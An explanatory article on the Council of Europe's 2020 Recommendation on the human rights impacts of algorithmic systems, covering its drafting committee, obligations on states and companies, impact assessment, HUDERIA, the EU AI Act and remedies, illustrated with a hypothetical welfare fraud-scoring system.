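# MSI-AUT and the Council of Europe Recommendation on the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems, CM/Rec(2020)1

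## The expert committee and the text it was asked to write

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 on the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems* gives guidelines for protecting human rights when governments and companies build, buy or use software that sorts, ranks, predicts or decides. A committee of 13 experts, known as MSI-AUT, drafted the guidelines in 2018 and 2019, and European governments adopted them through the Council's Committee of Ministers on 8 April 2020. The guidelines are not legally binding, and they apply to uses as different as spam filtering, recruitment, border control and predictive policing.

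### The Council of Europe and its recommendations

The Council of Europe is an intergovernmental organisation in Strasbourg that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU states belong to it. Ten countries founded it in 1949. The Council of Europe's *Member States* page now lists 46 members, including the United Kingdom, Türkiye, Switzerland, Ukraine and Azerbaijan. There were 47 when the Recommendation appeared, but the Committee of Ministers ended Russia's membership on 16 March 2022, after 26 years (Council of Europe, 2022).

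Every member state has signed up to the European Convention on Human Rights ("the Convention"), and the European Court of Human Rights oversees how states apply it, according to the Council of Europe's *About us* page. People who believe a state has violated their Convention rights can take that state to the Court. If they win, the Committee of Ministers supervises how the state carries out the judgment.

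The Committee of Ministers is the Council of Europe's decision-making body. Under the Statute, the organisation's founding treaty, each member state's foreign minister sits on the Committee and has one vote. Deputies handle much of the business, and they adopted the Recommendation at their 1373rd meeting. They acted under Article 15.b of the Statute, which lets the Committee address recommendations to governments on matters where it has agreed a common policy. Recommendations "are not binding on member States", according to the Council of Europe's *Information on Committee of Ministers' adopted texts*, but the Committee may ask governments what they have done about them.

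In *Roundtable on Regulation in the 21st Century*, the organisation's Legal Adviser, Jörg Polakiewicz, said that because of this status, recommendations use "should" where treaties use "shall" and "must", and leave out the closing clauses on signature and entry into force. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, often after years of ratification, whereas a recommendation takes effect for all member states on adoption. It is also easier to pass. The Statute requires a unanimous vote, but since November 1994 the deputies have had a gentleman's agreement that nobody will insist on unanimity once two thirds are in favour.

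Polakiewicz nevertheless credited recommendations with real authority, and pointed out that governments sometimes enter "reservations" to them, which makes little legal sense for a non-binding text. The practice suggests that some governments read recommendations as norms they may have to answer for, but it is weak evidence because, by Polakiewicz's own account, it is rare. A 1987 recommendation on police use of personal data is a stronger example. Its principles became binding on the states in the Schengen border-free area, but only because those states committed themselves to them in a separate treaty.

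The 2020 guidelines also usually use "should", but under their opening paragraph member states "shall refrain" from violating human rights through algorithmic systems. The stronger verb creates no new duty, because the Convention already forbids those violations.

### MSI-AUT

MSI-AUT was a Council of Europe expert committee that studied what "automated data processing and different forms of artificial intelligence" mean for human rights. Its terms of reference ran from 1 January 2018 to 31 December 2019. It worked under the Steering Committee on Media and Information Society (CDMSI), which is made up of government delegates. MSI-AUT met twice a year for two days at a time, on an annual meetings budget of €34,100.

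The Committee of Ministers gave MSI-AUT three tasks: to follow up an earlier study of algorithms, to study how new digital technologies including AI affect people's rights, and to study defamation law across borders. The follow-up was to be done "with a view to the preparation of a possible standard setting instrument", so the mandate did not guarantee a recommendation. The Council of Europe's *Rapport de réunion* (2018) records that at their first meeting, in March 2018, the experts considered a draft recommendation and a shorter statement on manipulation, and appointed a rapporteur to prepare the recommendation.

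MSI-AUT had to follow up *Algorithms and Human Rights* (2018), a Council of Europe study by an earlier expert committee on internet intermediaries, MSI-NET. According to the Council of Europe's report of one of MSI-NET's meetings, its members had agreed to suggest further work towards standard-setting. They examined the rights at stake one at a time, from fair trial to free elections, and concluded that there was far too little information for well-founded decisions. For the time being they advised regulatory restraint, and considered transparency and accountability measures a more suitable first step than direct regulation. They also held that states are responsible for devising ways to make algorithms accountable, and that automated decisions may have no place at all in some areas of life. Two years later, the Recommendation repeated these last two positions but largely dropped the restraint,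 and the ministers asked for laws, regulators and enforcement.

The CDMSI designated state representatives for seven of MSI-AUT's 13 seats, and the Secretary General appointed independent experts to the other six. The project belonged to the organisation's media branch, and the terms of reference required these six to have expertise in freedom of expression and media independence. The resulting committee had broader expertise. The Council of Europe's *Committee Members* (2018) list includes a professor of informatics (Abraham Bernstein), a computer security researcher (Seda Gürses), a philosopher (Luciano Floridi) and at least five lawyers.

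Seven names on the list have a country beside them, which matches the number of state seats. Only two of those people, Jorge Cancio of Switzerland and Evgenios Nastos of Greece, then worked for a ministry or government office. The members elected Luukas Ilves of Estonia as chair. He was deputy director of the Lisbon Council, a think tank. The vice-chair, Wolfgang Schulz, was a law professor in Hamburg who had chaired MSI-NET. Pierluigi Perri and Joe McNamee were co-rapporteurs for the draft Recommendation. Perri, a professor of computer law in Milan, sat for Italy. McNamee sat for Ireland, and the Council of Europe's *Participants* (2018) list for the first meeting gives McNamee's job as executive director of European Digital Rights, a campaign group.

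No member worked for a technology company. Companies attended as non-voting participants, as did the EU, observer states such as Canada and Japan, UN agencies, academics and civil society. Google, Deutsche Telekom and Reporters Without Borders sent people to the first meeting. At the last one, in September 2019, Microsoft had two representatives and Google had one. Amnesty International, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the European Commission also attended. The lack of a vote probably mattered little. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2019) on that session, the members settled the draft by consensus after a line-by-line reading, in which they incorporated comments from participants as well as their own.

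The committee produced three other texts:

- A declaration on manipulation by algorithms, which the Committee of Ministers adopted on 13 February 2019, "without change" to the experts' draft. In the Council of Europe's *Declaration by the Committee of Ministers on the manipulative capabilities* (2019), the ministers warned of a growing threat to people's ability to form opinions independently of automated systems, and encouraged states to open public debates on where permissible persuasion ends and manipulation begins.
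- A study of who should answer for harm done by AI, by the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2019), in *Responsibility and AI*. Its main demand, as summarised in the Council of Europe's *Focus on responsible AI* (2019), is that governments make companies that profit from AI bear the consequences of its adverse effects.
- A study of defamation law by an outside expert, Emeric Prévost (2019), in *Study on forms of liability and jurisdictional issues*. It concerns claimants who sue in whichever country's courts favour them, however thin the connection, and the self-censorship this can cause among journalists and academics.

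### Algorithmic systems and high risk

Although MSI-AUT's full name included "artificial intelligence", the phrase appears nowhere in the adopted Recommendation. At their first meeting, the experts had decided not to define AI for Yeung's study and to discuss properties such as autonomy and learning instead. The Recommendation covers the wider category of algorithmic systems. Paragraph 2 of Chapter A defines these as applications, often based on mathematical optimisation, that carry out at least one task from a long list. Some of the tasks involve handling data, for example collecting, sorting or classifying them or drawing inferences from them. In others, the system prioritises, recommends or decides.

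Nothing on that list requires machine learning. Suppose a welfare office uses a program that compares each application with income limits and household sizes that officials have typed in, rejects those over the limit and ranks the rest by urgency. This program classifies, prioritises and decides without having learned anything from data. The guidelines probably cover it, even though the Council of Europe adds in its definition that such systems automate activities in a way that allows "adaptive services at scale and in real time", and a fixed rule does not adapt. Paragraph 6 of Chapter A covers systems that run on "generalised rules or procedures", and paragraph 14 refers to systems "whether learning or non-learning".

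Using the word "system" instead of "algorithm" also broadens the Recommendation's scope. MSI-NET had pointed out that bias can be in a dataset, where inspecting the algorithm alone won't reveal it. The definition therefore covers algorithms together with the settings in which people apply them, and the later guidelines address data, staff, purchasing and complaints as well as code. Paragraph 6 extends the scope further, to people whose data a system never uses. For example, a traffic model built entirely on simulations can still change the streets they live on.

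Many of the strictest guidelines apply only to "high risk" uses, and paragraph 11 defines the term. A use is high risk in either of two situations:

- the system forms part of processes or decisions that can have serious consequences for individuals; or
- people lack alternatives, and this makes an infringement of their rights particularly probable, including by introducing or amplifying "distributive injustice".

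One example in the same paragraph is a public service that people cannot opt out of, or can opt out of only with negative consequences. Another is the use of algorithms in the courts, where Article 6 of the Convention guarantees a fair trial. These algorithms may analyse cases, predict outcomes or assess the risk that an individual poses.

On this definition, risk depends on how a system is used, not on its technology. The welfare program is very simple software, yet it is very likely high risk, since a wrong rejection can leave a family without income and the family cannot apply elsewhere. A far more sophisticated model that recommends films is probably not high risk. The definition's main weakness is the word "serious", which the ministers did not define. Paragraph 9 helps somewhat by telling evaluators to weigh the severity, scale and likelihood of a possible violation, but it sets no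 thresholds, and the Recommendation does not list high-risk uses. Two authorities could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same system and both claim to have followed the text.

### Obligations of states, responsibilities of companies

The guidelines address states and companies in different terms. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2018) shows that the experts asked for this at their second meeting, when they wanted a clearer distinction between states' obligations, both negative and positive, and companies' social responsibility.

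A state's negative obligation is to refrain from violating rights itself. For example, a police force breaches it by using a discriminatory prediction tool. The positive obligation is to protect people from others. In the preamble, this means having laws and supervision that "prevent, detect, prohibit and remedy" violations, whether by public bodies or private firms. Both obligations come from the Convention, so they are binding regardless of what happens to the Recommendation.

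Companies are not parties to the Convention, and nobody can sue them before the European Court of Human Rights. The ministers instead based companies' responsibilities on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding framework the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under those principles, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which in practice means due diligence, or looking for the harm their products may do, preventing it and putting it right. Under Chapter C, this responsibility exists whether or not the state meets its own obligations and applies to firms of every size, although a small firm may use simpler means.

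When a parliament writes a guideline into national law, a company's responsibility becomes a legal duty in that country. Paragraph 1.3 of Chapter C also lists six paragraphs of the states' chapter that companies should uphold even where no such law exists, including those on testing and on telling people that an algorithm is involved in a decision. Many cases involve both the state and a company. If a welfare office buys its program from a private supplier, the office answers as part of the state and the supplier as a company. Under paragraph 12 of Chapter A, such arrangements need particular attention when responsibility is shared out.

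### Layout of the text

The Recommendation opens with a preamble, which recalls the Convention, the data protection treaty known as Convention 108 and the UN Guiding Principles. Nine requests to governments follow. The ministers ask them to:

1. review their laws, policies and own practices against the guidelines;
2. translate and circulate the text;
3. ensure through legislation and supervision that companies comply with the law and respect human rights;
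4. give supervisory bodies the money and authority to investigate;
5. consult everyone concerned, with particular attention to vulnerable groups;
6. build expertise in public and private institutions;
7. promote digital literacy;
8. take account of the environmental impact of large digital services;
9. review progress regularly and report on it.

All nine are addressed to governments. The guidelines have a separate chapter on companies, but formally the Recommendation applies to them only through the measures governments take to implement it.

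The guidelines are in an appendix. Chapter A, on scope and context, has 15 paragraphs and contains the definitions. Chapter B sets out the obligations of states in 30 paragraphs, and Chapter C sets out the responsibilities of companies in 20. Chapters B and C have the same six headings: general principles; data management; analysis and modelling; transparency, accountability and effective remedies; precautionary measures; and research, innovation and public awareness. Both chapters cover human rights impact assessments under precautionary measures.

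## Data checks, testing, impact assessment and the refusal of systems

Chapter B sets out checks that a public authority should make before and while using an algorithmic system, and when it should give the system up. A hypothetical example shows how these work together.

A city pays benefits to 1,000,000 people. It buys a system from a private supplier to score every claimant for likely fraud. One per cent of claimants are committing fraud. The system flags 90% of them, but it also flags 5% of honest claimants.

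| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing fraud | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

About 85% of the people flagged are innocent. The supplier could still truthfully advertise the system as 95% accurate, because it classifies 949,500 people correctly. Honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 99 to one, so even a low error rate among them means a very large number of people are wrongly flagged.

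In paragraph 5 of Chapter A, the Council of Europe treats errors as inevitable in statistical models and points out that their number grows with the number of people affected. The same software that wrongly flags 49,500 people in the city would wrongly flag 495 in a town with 10,000 claimants. A larger dataset would not necessarily make the system more accurate. The Council also warns of feedback loops. If the city investigates only the people the system flags, it will find fraud only among them, and a model retrained on those findings will flag more people like them.

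The system is high risk under the Recommendation, because claimants cannot opt out and a false flag can cost them their income.

### Data and experiments

Under paragraph 2.2 of Chapter B (B 2.2), an authority that builds or buys a system should check where the data came from, what shortcomings they have and whether anyone could use them out of context. It should also look for proxies, data that stand in for characteristics such as race, gender, religion or social origin.

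Suppose the supplier trained its model on the city's past fraud cases. Those cases show whom inspectors chose to investigate, which is not the same as who committed fraud. If inspectors concentrated on districts where many migrants live, postcodes can act as a proxy for ethnic origin even if the supplier deletes ethnicity from the data.

B 2.2 also covers the data a system produces. A fraud score is new and sensitive information about a person, and the city should consider what else people might do with it. It should also consider whether someone could identify individuals in data that were meant to be anonymous or pseudonymous (with names replaced by codes, for instance). In the Council of Europe's *Opinion on the Draft Recommendation on the Human Rights Impact* (2019), the consultative committee for Convention 108 objected to the word "risk" for pseudonymous data and called identification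 an inherent possibility. The city should then take "appropriate action" on whatever it finds, but B 2.2 sets no minimum standard of data quality.

If the city wants to try the system on real claimants first, B 3.1 may apply. It covers "computational experimentation" likely to have significant effects on human rights. States should allow such experiments only after an impact assessment. Whoever runs one should seek free, specific, informed and unambiguous consent in advance and give participants an accessible way to withdraw it. States should ban outright any experiment designed to deceive or exploit people.

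The ministers did not define experimentation, so the city could call its trial a "phased introduction" and skip asking for consent. Consent is also a doubtful safeguard, because claimants depend on the city for their income and many would worry that refusing makes them look guilty.

### Testing and comparison with alternatives

Under B 3.3, testing and auditing should take place before, during and after deployment, and should cover discrimination, privacy and security as well as whether the system works. If tests show significant restrictions on human rights, the authority should correct them immediately or suspend the system until it can do so.

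The city needs error rates for each group as well as an overall rate. Suppose one in eight honest claimants comes from a migrant household, and the system wrongly flags 12% of this group but only 4% of everyone else. The overall rate is still 5%, or 49,500 people, but honest claimants from migrant households are three times as likely as others to be wrongly flagged. A test sample with few migrants in it could easily miss this. B 3.5 therefore recommends representative samples when authorities test on personal data, with no relevant group over- or under-represented. The Convention 108 committee objected that diverse samples make no sense for a system that concerns only one specific group. This seems right, but it doesn't apply to the city, whose system covers every claimant.

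Under B 3.4, by contrast, authorities should test without real personal data where possible. Simulated claimants protect privacy, but they may not reveal how the system treats actual migrant households. The words "where possible" allow tests with real data too. B 3.4 also rules out reusing test samples or outputs in a new context without new testing, so a second city could not simply build its own system on the first city's fraud scores.

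States should also arrange public and independent evaluations of whether a system's goal is lawful and legitimate. The Council of Europe's data protection committee thought this unnecessary because the law that allows the system should already have settled the question, so only the way the system pursues its goal would need assessing. That argument holds where a parliament has authorised a particular system, but it is less convincing where a city relies on a general power to prevent fraud, because perhaps nobody has considered whether scoring a million people is a legitimate use of that power.

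Under B 3.5, states should ensure that development stops if testing or deployment pushes risks or costs onto specific individuals or groups. This sentence is hard to apply. Read literally, it would end almost any fraud detection, because some honest people will always be investigated. The Convention 108 committee also criticised the word "costs", which is not standard in assessing risks to human rights. A workable reading would limit the sentence to serious or unfairly distributed burdens, but the text does not include that limit.

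Under B 3.6, authorities should also compare a system with other options in public services and other high-risk settings. If the city picked 58,500 claimants at random, it would find about 585 fraudsters. The system finds 9,000, about 15 times as many. It might not do better than experienced caseworkers, or than a simpler model that flags fewer people. If another system caught only 70% of fraud but wrongly flagged 1% of honest claimants, the city would find 7,000 fraudsters instead of 9,000, and accuse 9,900 innocent people instead of 49,500.

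### Impact assessment and independent review

The city tests the system to find out how often it is wrong. A human rights impact assessment is a documented study of what the system could do to people's rights and how to prevent harm. A flag that leads to a letter requesting payslips does far less damage than one that stops payments the same day, even at the same error rate.

Under B 5.2, the city should carry out its first assessment before procurement, when it can still choose another supplier or buy nothing. It should repeat the assessment during development, at regular milestones and throughout use, and consult people each time. The supplier should not be able to block this work by invoking trade secrets. Because the system is high risk, the assessment should also examine how the system might change institutions, for example by making caseworkers reluctant to overrule a score. It should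 include clear recommendations to prevent or reduce the risks.

Independent experts should then review the assessment, and the city should publish it. B 5.3 also provides for including affected people "as actors with real decision-making power, where appropriate". This is a strong demand, but the exception is large because the city will usually decide what is appropriate. The ministers also did not say who should appoint the experts.

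An assessment of one system can miss harm that several systems cause together. If the city's housing office uses the fraud score to rank applicants for flats, a family can lose both its income and its place in the queue because of one false flag. Under B 5.6, states should monitor such interactions, and keep enough know-how and control when they buy from private firms.

### When to refuse a system

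Under B 5.4, no public authority should use a system if an assessment identifies significant human rights risks that nobody can mitigate. An authority already using the system should stop, at least until it has taken adequate measures. B 5.4 has no exception for useful systems, so the city could not justify an unmitigated risk by pointing to the 9,000 fraudsters it catches.

The city would probably argue that it can mitigate the risk by having a caseworker check every flag before payments stop. At half an hour each, 58,500 checks take 29,250 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 18 people. The argument is reasonable if the city hires them, but if it assigns only two people, the checks will be a formality and the risk will remain.

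Paragraph 15 of Chapter A contains a broader, precautionary rule. States should "require the refusal of certain systems" in either of two situations:

- deployment leads to high risks of irreversible damage; or
- a system's opacity makes human control and oversight impractical.

The rule is precautionary because a state does not have to wait for the damage to happen. In the city's case, officials can repay withheld benefits, but they may be unable to undo an eviction for missed rent. Whether this is a "high risk" of irreversible damage depends on how quickly payments stop and how many families have savings.

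Opacity could be the bigger obstacle. A caseworker who sees a score of 87 out of 100 without reasons cannot tell whether the flag is wrong, however long they spend checking. Paragraph 14 describes opacity as sometimes deliberate, so the term probably covers a supplier's secrecy as well as a model's complexity. The city could remove this ground for refusal by buying only a system that gives usable reasons for its scores.

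Unlike B 5.4, paragraph 15 is not limited to public authorities, so a state could follow it by banning private systems too. But "certain systems" is vague, and the ministers did not name any public service where algorithms should not be used. They left that to public debates, which states should support under B 5.7. Under paragraph 15, states that invest in a system should also plan for its possible abandonment. The city would need a contract it can leave and staff who can still process claims without the software.

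### The rules for companies

Companies have their own, generally looser, version of these rules in Chapter C.

| Matter | Public authorities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Assess origin, bias, proxies and misuse (B 2.2) | Be aware of risks in training data and respond to errors and bias (C 3.1) |
| Risks or costs pushed onto particular groups | Stop development (B 3.5) | Stop or adjust development (C 3.2) |
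| Timing of impact assessments | Before procurement, during development and in use (B 5.2) | No starting point given (C 5.3) |
| Publication | Assessments publicly accessible (B 5.3) | High-risk results public, subject to legal secrecy (C 5.3) |
| Serious problems | No use if significant risks cannot be mitigated (B 5.4) | Fix failures quickly and suspend activities "where appropriate" (C 5.4) |

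C 1.3 narrows the gap by extending six of the state standards to companies. These standards cover ongoing review, public awareness, people's control over their data, experiments, testing, and the identifiability of algorithmic decisions. The rules on consent to experiments and on suspension after failed tests therefore apply to companies too. The six do not include B 5.1 to 5.4, which cover impact assessment and refusal.

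Chapter C has some demanding rules of its own for companies. They should follow a standard due diligence framework to avoid discrimination (C 1.4), and secure their systems against misuse, including illegal access by their own staff (C 3.3). Under C 5.1 they should submit high-risk systems for regular independent expert review. The same paragraph is much weaker on regulators, because companies only "should have the possibility" to notify and consult them about high risks, so a company that never does so still follows the guideline. Companies can leave legally protected secrets out of the published assessment, but should put them in an appendix that supervisory authorities can read.

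It is less clear whether a company must carry out an impact assessment. The last sentence of B 5.1 says assessments should be mandatory for "all algorithmic systems carrying high risks". The word "all" includes a bank's own software for refusing loans, for example, and the definition of high risk expressly covers decisions by private parties. But B 5.2 mentions only states and the firms that work with them or for them, and C 1.3 omits B 5.1.

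On the best reading of B 5.1, governments should pass a law that binds the bank. Until they do, the bank is covered only by its general responsibility for due diligence and by C 5.3, which is mainly about how to conduct an assessment. B 5.2, however, covers the city's supplier directly through its contract with a public authority.

### The missing method and HUDERIA

In its November 2019 opinion, the Convention 108 committee welcomed the central role of impact assessments but noted that the draft seemed to give no guidance on how to do one. It also questioned whether they suit small-scale uses, since organisations usually assess large processes. The adopted text still lacks guidance on how to do an assessment. Under B 5.1, states should develop standards, indicators and methods together, but the provision contains none.

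The committee also criticised the threshold of high risk as narrower than in data protection law. Under Article 10.2 of Convention 108+, organisations must examine the likely impact on people's rights before they process personal data, whatever the level of risk. The criticism is fair of mandatory assessments, but B 5.1 also recommends optional assessments for any system with "potentially significant" impacts. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation likewise formally requires an impact assessment only where a high risk is likely, as the committee acknowledged. The Recommendation is wider than data protection law in one respect, because it also covers systems that use no personal data.

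The Council of Europe later produced a method, called HUDERIA, for assessing the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted the methodology in November 2024. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) sets out four elements:

1. **Context-based risk analysis.** A team describes the system, its setting and the people it may affect. It rates each possible harm by seriousness, by how many people it affects and for how long, by reversibility and by probability. It then decides whether to stop there, continue or abandon the system.
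2. **Stakeholder engagement.** The team works out whose views it lacks and consults them.
3. **Risk and impact assessment.** The team examines how each harm could occur and who would suffer most, and revises its ratings.
4. **Mitigation plan.** The team chooses measures in order of preference: avoid the harm, reduce it, restore people to their earlier position, or compensate them.

The team should repeat the process when the system or its surroundings change. The risk analysis also includes "zero questions" about whether to build or use the system at all, such as whether existing processes would solve the problem better. For the city, these questions overlap with the comparison in B 3.6.

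HUDERIA largely answers the complaint about method, and its early exit for low-risk systems addresses the worry about small-scale uses. But it gives no formula for combining the ratings, so two cities could still reach different results on the same software. It is also more lenient than the Recommendation in places, so a city could complete HUDERIA and still fall short of the 2020 guidelines. Stakeholder engagement is optional in HUDERIA, whereas B 5.2 calls for consultation. HUDERIA teams also weigh a system's benefits against its risks, while B 5.4 rules out use by public authorities if significant risks cannot be mitigated.

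The method is not binding, and parts of it are unfinished. The 2026 booklet contains detailed resources only for the risk analysis. According to the booklet, the Committee of Ministers "approved" these resources in February 2026, but the decision itself, the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026), records that the ministers' deputies only "took note" of them. The Council of Europe's terms of reference for a new steering committee, CDNET, give it until 31 December 2026 to complete guidance on stakeholder engagement and on roles and responsibilities. According to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026), CDNET put off work on templates at its first meeting in April 2026 and set up a working group on procurement guidelines, which a city buying software would probably need most.

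Ukraine piloted HUDERIA in 2024 and 2025. Its digital ministry gave each participating company a mentor with a legal focus, and the companies assessed products including a video analytics platform, a fitness app and a tool that fills in doctors' reports. Leslie and Klymchuk, in *From Treaty to Practice*, report that participants wanted basic human rights training, more examples of how to judge severity, and help checking compliance with EU law at the same time. In August 2025 the ministry added HUDERIA to the services of its AI sandbox, a programme for testing new products.

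The pilot suggests that small companies can use the method with expert help. It is not evidence that HUDERIA prevents harm, since Leslie and Klymchuk do not describe any company changing or dropping a product because of it. Neither is an independent observer, because Leslie's university helped develop HUDERIA and Klymchuk advises a Ukrainian deputy minister.

### The EU's binding assessment

Article 27 of the EU AI Act will make some of these assessments a legal duty in the 27 EU states. Certain organisations must assess a high-risk AI system's impact on fundamental rights before they deploy it. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of certain other systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. It excludes high-risk systems for critical infrastructure.

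The invented city and the bank would probably both have to comply with Article 27. Most private employers that use recruitment software would not, although such software is on the AI Act's high-risk list. Article 27 is therefore narrower than the broadest reading of B 5.1. The AI Act also covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so it probably excludes a benefits program that follows rules officials typed in. The Recommendation probably covers both kinds of system.

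The timing and review differ too. B 5.2 calls for an assessment before procurement, whereas Article 27 requires one before deployment, when the city may already have paid for the system. The city must send its Article 27 results to a market surveillance authority, a national regulator, while B 5.3 asks for independent expert review and publication.

The EU has also postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as employment and credit assessment. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported. The new date also applies to Article 27, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published in November 2026. The Commission has drafted a questionnaire that organisations will have to use for the assessment, and is accepting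 comments on it until 15 January 2027.

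## Transparency, challenge and remedy, and how far the guidelines can be enforced

A city can test and assess its fraud-scoring system properly and still stop the wrong person's payments. Suppose a cleaner who claims housing benefit works irregular hours and has always declared her income honestly. The system flags her for possible fraud because her pay fluctuates, and a caseworker suspends her benefit.

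### From first notice to a human decision

Under B 4.2, people should be able to tell at the "initial interaction" that an algorithm plays a part in a decision that may significantly affect their rights. This covers decisions "taken or aided by" algorithms, so the city should tell the cleaner about the algorithm even though a caseworker signed the letter. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation is narrower, because it applies to decisions based solely on automated processing.

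The timing of the initial interaction is less clear, since the cleaner never deals with the scoring system herself. If the phrase means her first contact with the benefits office, the city should tell her about the algorithm on the application form. If it means her first contact about the suspected fraud, she may learn of the algorithm only after her money has stopped. The first reading fits better with B 2.1, under which people should know in advance how a system will process their data, for what purposes and with what possible outcomes.

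Under B 2.1, deliberately making oneself "illegible to automation" is also a legitimate way for people to control their data. For example, someone might feed false clicks to a program that tracks their browsing. States can restrict this by law where necessary in a democratic society, so the cleaner could not rely on B 2.1 to withhold her payslips.

Under B 4.3, the city should explain the system's existence, process, rationale, reasoning and possible outcome, promptly and in easy-to-read language. She needs to know that the system counted the changes in her monthly pay against her, so that she can answer with her shift records. A letter saying only that she scored 87 out of 100 would not be enough. B 4.1 calls for particularly high standards of explainability in high-risk uses such as this one.

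The explanation should also cover the "collective" level, which presumably means how the system treats groups. But B 4.3 does not expressly require the city to tell the cleaner the system's error rates for each group, and she cannot detect discrimination from her own letter.

She should be able to contest the decision, with an opportunity to be heard, a thorough review and the possibility of a non-automated decision. She cannot waive this right, so the city should not make claimants accept their scores as final before it pays them. The procedure should also be affordable, with contact points and hotlines that are easy to reach.

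The ministers did not define a non-automated decision. If a second caseworker looks at the same score and confirms it, a human has made the decision but the cleaner is no better off. The words "thorough review" suggest that the caseworker should examine her payslips afresh, and B 4.6 calls for reviewers with enough training to do this. More seriously, B 4.3 sets no deadline and does not require the city to keep paying while it considers a challenge, so she could lose her flat during a four-month review even if she eventually wins.

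### Learning from challenges

Under B 4.4, independent institutions with enough resources should oversee the number and type of challenges to systems that public authorities use. Authorities should use the results of these challenges to correct individual decisions and to improve a system or, if necessary, abandon it. They should regularly publish information on the challenges and what they did about them.

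These figures are useful, but they can be a badly misleading measure of accuracy. In the invented city, 49,500 of the 58,500 people flagged are innocent. If one in 20 of the innocent people challenges the flag and wins, the city will record 2,475 mistakes, about 4% of all flags. A manager who took this as the error rate would believe that 96% of the flags were right, when about 15% were.

The people who complain may also differ from those who don't. A claimant who speaks the official language well and has help from a union is probably more likely to complain. If the city corrects the system using only successful challenges, it may fix the errors that affect such people and leave the rest, so it should also check a random sample of flags that nobody challenged. B 4.4 does not call for this, although the regular testing under B 3.3 could include it.

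### Remedies under the Convention

If the city refuses to change its decision, the cleaner needs someone outside the benefits office to examine it. B 4.5 calls for judicial and non-judicial procedures, such as a court or an ombudsman, that comply with three articles of the Convention:

- **Article 6** guarantees a fair and public hearing within a reasonable time before an independent and impartial tribunal. It applies to criminal charges and to disputes over "civil rights and obligations", which include most disputes over welfare benefits. A judge who could not find out why the system flagged the cleaner would struggle to give her a fair hearing.
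- **Article 13** guarantees an effective remedy before a national authority for people with an arguable claim that someone has violated their Convention rights. The authority need not be a court, but it must be able to deal with the substance of the complaint and put things right.
- **Article 14** prohibits discrimination, on grounds such as sex, race, religion or national origin, in the enjoyment of the other Convention rights. The cleaner could not rely on it alone. She would have to connect it with another right, such as respect for private life under Article 8.

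All three already bind the city's government. B 4.5 mainly applies them to algorithms, and also calls for the same impartial review of violations by private companies. The cleaner should be able to go to court if other procedures prove insufficient or she prefers a judge. The city can also choose to go to court, and it has more money for lawyers. Under B 4.6, states should reduce legal and practical barriers to a remedy, which could mean providing legal aid or an interpreter.

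### A company's user

Chapter C gives a company's users much of this protection but a weaker claim to a new decision. For example, an online marketplace's fraud filter might wrongly flag a second-hand furniture seller's burst of sales as money laundering, lock his account and hide his listings.

Under C 2.1, the company should have told him beforehand that he could give or withdraw consent to "all uses" of his data, with both options equally easy to find. It should also have told him how it uses the data, how the system could affect him, and how to object or challenge a particular result. Read literally, the guideline on consent goes too far, because a real money launderer could withdraw consent to the filter. Data protection law avoids this problem by letting companies use personal data on other grounds, such as a legal obligation, but C 2.1 contains no such alternative.

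Under C 2.2, privacy settings should be visible, neutral and easy to understand. By default, companies should collect only data that are necessary and proportionate for a specific legitimate purpose, with tracking in "opt-out mode". The term is confusing, since an opt-out scheme normally runs until the user objects. Here it presumably means that tracking is off at first, because otherwise it would contradict the limit on default collection. C 2.2 also helps with the hidden listings, since a company that blocks, erases or quarantines user data should follow a fair procedure and quickly correct its mistakes.

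Under C 4.1, the company should tell users and the general public about the filter. Its terms of service should explain each stage of the complaint procedure, what the contact points have the power to do, and roughly how long a complaint will take. If the company changes its terms, people who refuse the new ones should not lose "basic services". The ministers did not define this term, so the marketplace could argue that it covers browsing but not selling.

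Under C 4.2, the seller should be able to contact a human reviewer directly. But C 4.2 does not include the hearing or the non-automated decision in B 4.3, and C 1.3, which extends some state standards to companies, does not extend B 4.3. The company could therefore give him a reviewer who has no power to unlock the account. C 4.4 partly closes this gap, because all complaints should allow for an impartial and independent review without unwarranted delay.

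C 4.4 also calls for collective redress, which lets people with the same complaint act together. If the filter costs 10,000 sellers €30 each, few will hire a lawyer, but a joint claim for €300,000 may be worth bringing. Terms of service should not contain waivers of rights or obstacles to remedies. A clause that forced the seller into private arbitration instead of court would probably break this guideline.

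Companies should publish the number, type and outcome of complaints (C 4.3), but these figures have the same weakness as the city's. Outside researchers could learn more by comparing the accounts the filter locked with those it left alone. Under C 6.2, companies should give independent researchers, the media and civil society organisations access to relevant individual data and metadata, including data marked for deletion. Without the deleted data, outsiders could not study the listings the company removed.

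This access is hard to reconcile with the seller's control over his own data. A seller who withdraws his consent probably does not expect a journalist to receive his sales records. The ministers made access subject to privacy and data protection rules, so a company could often justify releasing only anonymised data.

### Trade secrets

The cleaner, the seller and the researchers may all be told that the information they want is a trade secret. Under B 4.1, laws on trade secrets and intellectual property should not prevent appropriate transparency, and neither states nor companies should try to use them to prevent it. The same applies to impact assessments under B 5.2, but C 5.3 lets companies move legally protected material from the published results to an appendix for supervisors.

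B 5.2 and C 5.3 are compatible because they concern different readers. The people who carry out an assessment need to see everything relevant to human rights, even if the company does not publish all of it. But B 4.1 and C 5.3 can conflict. Suppose the weight that a bank's loan model gives to irregular pay is legally a trade secret. Under C 5.3, the bank could confine it to the appendix, although a rejected applicant may need to know it.

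The best way to reconcile them is to read C 5.3 narrowly. It concerns the published assessment, so it gives no reason to refuse an individual explanation. It also protects only "secrecy safeguarded by law", and national parliaments decide how far that protection goes. A parliament that followed B 4.1 would narrow the exception in C 5.3 by limiting trade secret protection where it blocked transparency. Without such a change, the exception stays as wide as national law makes it.

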